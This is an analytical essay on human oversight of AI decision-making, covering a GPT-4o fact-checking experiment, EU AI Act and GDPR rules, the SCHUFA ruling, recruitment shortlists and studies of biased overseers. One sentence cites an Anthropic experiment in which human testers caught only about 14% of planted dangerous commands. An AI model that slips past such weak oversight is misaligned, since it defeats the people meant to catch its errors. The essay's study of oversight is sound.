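The most serious challenge to their programme is the question of why people should check everything when they check badly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The economists wanted to know which statements to give to the AI, which to people and which to both.

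Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, corrected so that it is accurate on average. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The system should automate a case whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

At x = 0.5 the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. At x = 0.81 the AI was right 81% of the time and people were right about 79% of the time, because they put too much weight on their own opinions. The best policy was to automate statements with x below 0.33 or above 0.69. A second experiment compared several policies.

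| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than having people decide all of them with the AI's help. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's estimates for their cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

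Better AI reduces the share of cases that people should decide. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it falls from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Leaving those cases to people would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over full automation. If people made every final decision with the newer model's help, they would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the model alone. These predictions assume people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to the older one's.

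The participants were members of the public, the statements were politically neutral and every mistake counted equally. In a hospital, some mistakes do more harm than others. A confident AI may still be wrong in 5% of cases, an error rate that is acceptable for booking blood tests but not for removing prostates. Automation is therefore most defensible where the AI is more accurate than a person working with it, errors are easy to correct, and someone still checks a sample of its decisions.

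Other decisions are better left to people, or at least kept free of suggestions until late. One example is judging how much a patient minds incontinence, because no accuracy score can show that the software gives this the right weight for him. Working without suggestions also gives people practice. In the earlier example with good software, the urologist was right about 70 of 100 patients alone and 81.4 with help. If she made one prediction in ten without the software, she would be wrong about roughly one more patient in every hundred.

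She can avoid that loss by judging every tenth case before she sees the software's prediction. But knowing she will see the prediction may make her try less hard, so the hospital should sometimes test her on old cases with known outcomes, without the software.

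## What does the law require of human oversight?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals and employers, who use it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older privacy law, instead restricts decisions made without human involvement. European law does not expressly require a hospital to test its urologists regularly without AI software.

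### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must enable its overseers to

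1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
2. remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

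The list covers most of the power and knowledge that an overseer needs, but little of the alertness and motivation. It requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, so a provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The five abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't mention omitted options, but if the prostate software hid the treatments below its cut-off, the hospital could argue that the urologist couldn't interpret the ranking correctly.

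A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can cause some of the worst harm in these areas.

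### What deployers must do

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them.

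A hospital would breach these rules if its designated overseer had no authority to reject a ranking. But the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee, no minimum time for each, and no share of errors that overseers must catch. If a hospital gave a well-trained urologist 200 proposals a day, it would be open to dispute whether the required "support" includes time to review them. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both recruitment and medicine, since a suitable workload for one would make little sense for the other. The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, and those guidelines could be more specific.

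### Which duties apply now

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
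| GDPR limits on automated decisions (Article 22) | 25 May 2018 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

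Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that keeps selling an old shortlisting model unchanged could therefore avoid duties that apply to a competitor with a better new one. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the systems haven't changed. For regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where product law already protects people at least as well.

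Of the rules that apply today, the AI literacy duty comes closest to governing what overseers must know. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When influence becomes illegal

Article 5 prohibits some forms of manipulation outright, whether or not a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

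1. someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
2. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. these have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently;
4. this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

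The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret the law (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The ban can apply without harmful intent. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages excessive exercise until someone has a heart attack. The ban would cover it even if the provider only wanted to keep people healthy. It can also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending this. The law is broader than the philosophical definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because it can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist.

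The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the victims are. Irreversible harm typically counts as significant, while brief and reversible harm may not. In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission places this outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it, although many philosophers would still call it manipulation.

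The vendor deliberately used the red banner to exaggerate the prostate patient's risk, which could well be illegal. The banner's literal truth is not a complete defence, because the guidelines draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead through its presentation. Unnecessary surgery can cause permanent incontinence, and that harm counts even though the banner influenced the doctor rather than the patient. But a regulator would have to show that the banner appreciably impaired the judgment of a specialist who had the scans in front of her. The preselected default would be harder to prohibit, because the vendor only wanted to make the form faster to complete.

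Companies that violate the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Most steering by AI suggestions will therefore remain legal.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

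The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for an organisation to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA gave her only general information about how it had calculated her score, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

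The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had rights against the bank, which didn't know how the score was calculated, but no Article 22 rights against the agency that calculated it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they haven't objected.

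In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority, but the score often had real authority. The judgment attaches legal consequences to real authority, but the Court did not say how much influence a score must have to trigger them.

### A recruiter accepts a shortlist

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a post. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe how typical software would handle them. It extracts the facts from each CV and the job description, converts both into comparable numbers, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. The recruiter accepts a shortlist of ten without looking at the other 390 applications, interviews the ten and hires one.

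The recruiter's own judgment plays a large part in the decisions about the ten. The other 390 were ruled out without anyone reading their applications. That looks like a solely automated decision even without the SCHUFA judgment, and the GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. Having the recruiter click "reject all" would probably not change this, because European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. If an outside agency supplies the scores on its own responsibility, SCHUFA suggests that the agency has made the decision. If the agency only processes data on the company's behalf, the company is responsible for both steps.

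A recruiter who glances at all 400 applications is a harder case. Suppose she rejects 95% of applicants with low scores. The company could test whether she follows the scores or merely agrees with them by running the same kind of test as the hospital, showing recruiters the same applications with different scores. If they reject 95% of applicants shown with a low score and 60% of the same applicants shown with a high one, the score changes the outcome for about 35 in 100. A court would then have a measure of the score's influence, but it would still have to decide whether that amounts to drawing "strongly" on the score.

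The AI Act, by contrast, lists recruitment software as high-risk even though a person makes the final decision. From December 2027, the vendor of a new system will have to make oversight possible, and the company will have to assign oversight to a competent recruiter, keep logs and tell applicants about the software. If the company does this, accepting every shortlist does not in itself breach Article 26. The company could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still violate the GDPR.

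The vendor may not be able to give the recruiter the information she needs. Punzi and colleagues, several of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, consider shortlisting software built on another company's language model. The vendor is responsible for compliance but may not know enough about the model to show that the software complies, and the employer then struggles to oversee the system. The amended Act requires the vendor and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs. How much this helps will depend partly on how well the developer understands why the model ranks one CV above another.

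Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act permits most such decisions, but the people affected can make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer in London may therefore let software reject the 390 if it provides these safeguards, while an employer in Paris must first qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions.

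### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could override the software, and some required meaningful human input. All of them assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence shows they mostly cannot. He argues that the policies still make faulty or controversial systems seem safe to adopt, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for them. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, makes a similar complaint in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He thinks too many people stop worrying about AI once they hear that a human oversees it.

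In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score at sentencing, provided that they read a written warning about its limits and that the score was not decisive. The disputed tool could stay in use partly because judges kept their discretion.

Green's argument depends on what would happen without the rule. Suppose oversight prevents a share d of the harm that flawed systems do, while the reassurance it offers increases the number of flawed systems in use by a share g. Total harm then rises if

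(1 + g)(1 − d) > 1, which means g > d / (1 − d).

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers stopped about 14% of the dangerous ones. If overseers prevented the same share of harm from flawed systems, an oversight rule would increase total harm if it raised the use of those systems by more than about 16%. If overseers prevented half of the harm, use would have to more than double before total harm increased. Nobody seems to have measured how much oversight rules increase use, so Green has shown that the danger is plausible but not how often it occurs. It is probably greatest where a system would be politically unacceptable without a human in charge, as in sentencing.

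Oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators, although the information in the control room was confusing and misleading.

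The AI Act's fines apply mainly to providers and deployers, so the Act doesn't itself shift blame for the system's failures onto the recruiter. Her employer still might, by dismissing her for approving a discriminatory shortlist she had four minutes to check. The urologist is more exposed to blame, because patients and professional bodies can hold her responsible for the treatment she ordered. Individual responsibility is also useful, because an overseer who risks nothing has less reason to pay attention.

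### Do overseers stop discrimination?

One purpose of Article 14 is to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether people provide this protection. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these participants. The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well.

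Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. On their own, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans did not. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. They knew the system was biased and could override it, but the results were still discriminatory.

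Blind deference doesn't explain this, because participants chose the first applicant in a pair only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that person two points higher. Following either AI completely would have earned most of them more. The experiment didn't test an AI deciding alone, but the generic AI would presumably have discriminated more than the participants did if it had always chosen the applicant with the higher grade. Oversight therefore probably reduced the generic AI's bias without removing it. It also reduced the fair AI's benefits, because participants' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

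The professionals knew only six facts about each applicant and faced no legal consequences. A real recruiter might take more care, but might also have stronger reasons to go along with a biased system. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the hiring model's measured accuracy from 91% to 85%, so a company interested only in performance might well have preferred the discriminatory version.

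### Checking the overseers

Green proposes moving the main check from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some private deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, but they don't have to test whether overseers catch errors. Ordinary private employers don't have to make the assessment. Green's proposal would require more than Article 27 does, but it would delay adoption, and a vendor's next update could make the evidence out of date.

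Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that institutions also review overrides for bias after deployment, because an override can introduce discrimination as well as correct it. Suppose the software shortlists 100 women and 100 men in a year, and recruiters reject 30 of the women and 20 of the men. The rejection rates differ by 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 12 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 400 women and 400 men, the margin would fall to about 6 points. A small employer that deletes its logs after the legal minimum of six months may therefore never have enough data, unless it pools its data with other employers. The Omnibus now lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias in an AI system, but it does not require them to check for bias.

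A relational account of oversight focuses on the people around the overseer. On this view, whether a recruiter can reject a shortlist depends on how her manager reacts, whether she has colleagues to compare notes with, and whether the vendor responds to complaints. The interviews support this, since participants were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. But responsibility can disappear when many people share it, so someone still needs the power and the duty to stop the system.

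Applicants are part of this network too. A woman whose CV the software misread could quickly spot the mistake, but a recruiter who never opened her file could not. The AI Act will require the company to tell her that it uses such a system, and it gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. She can also complain to the authorities. But she first has to suspect a mistake, and a standard rejection letter gives her little reason to do so.
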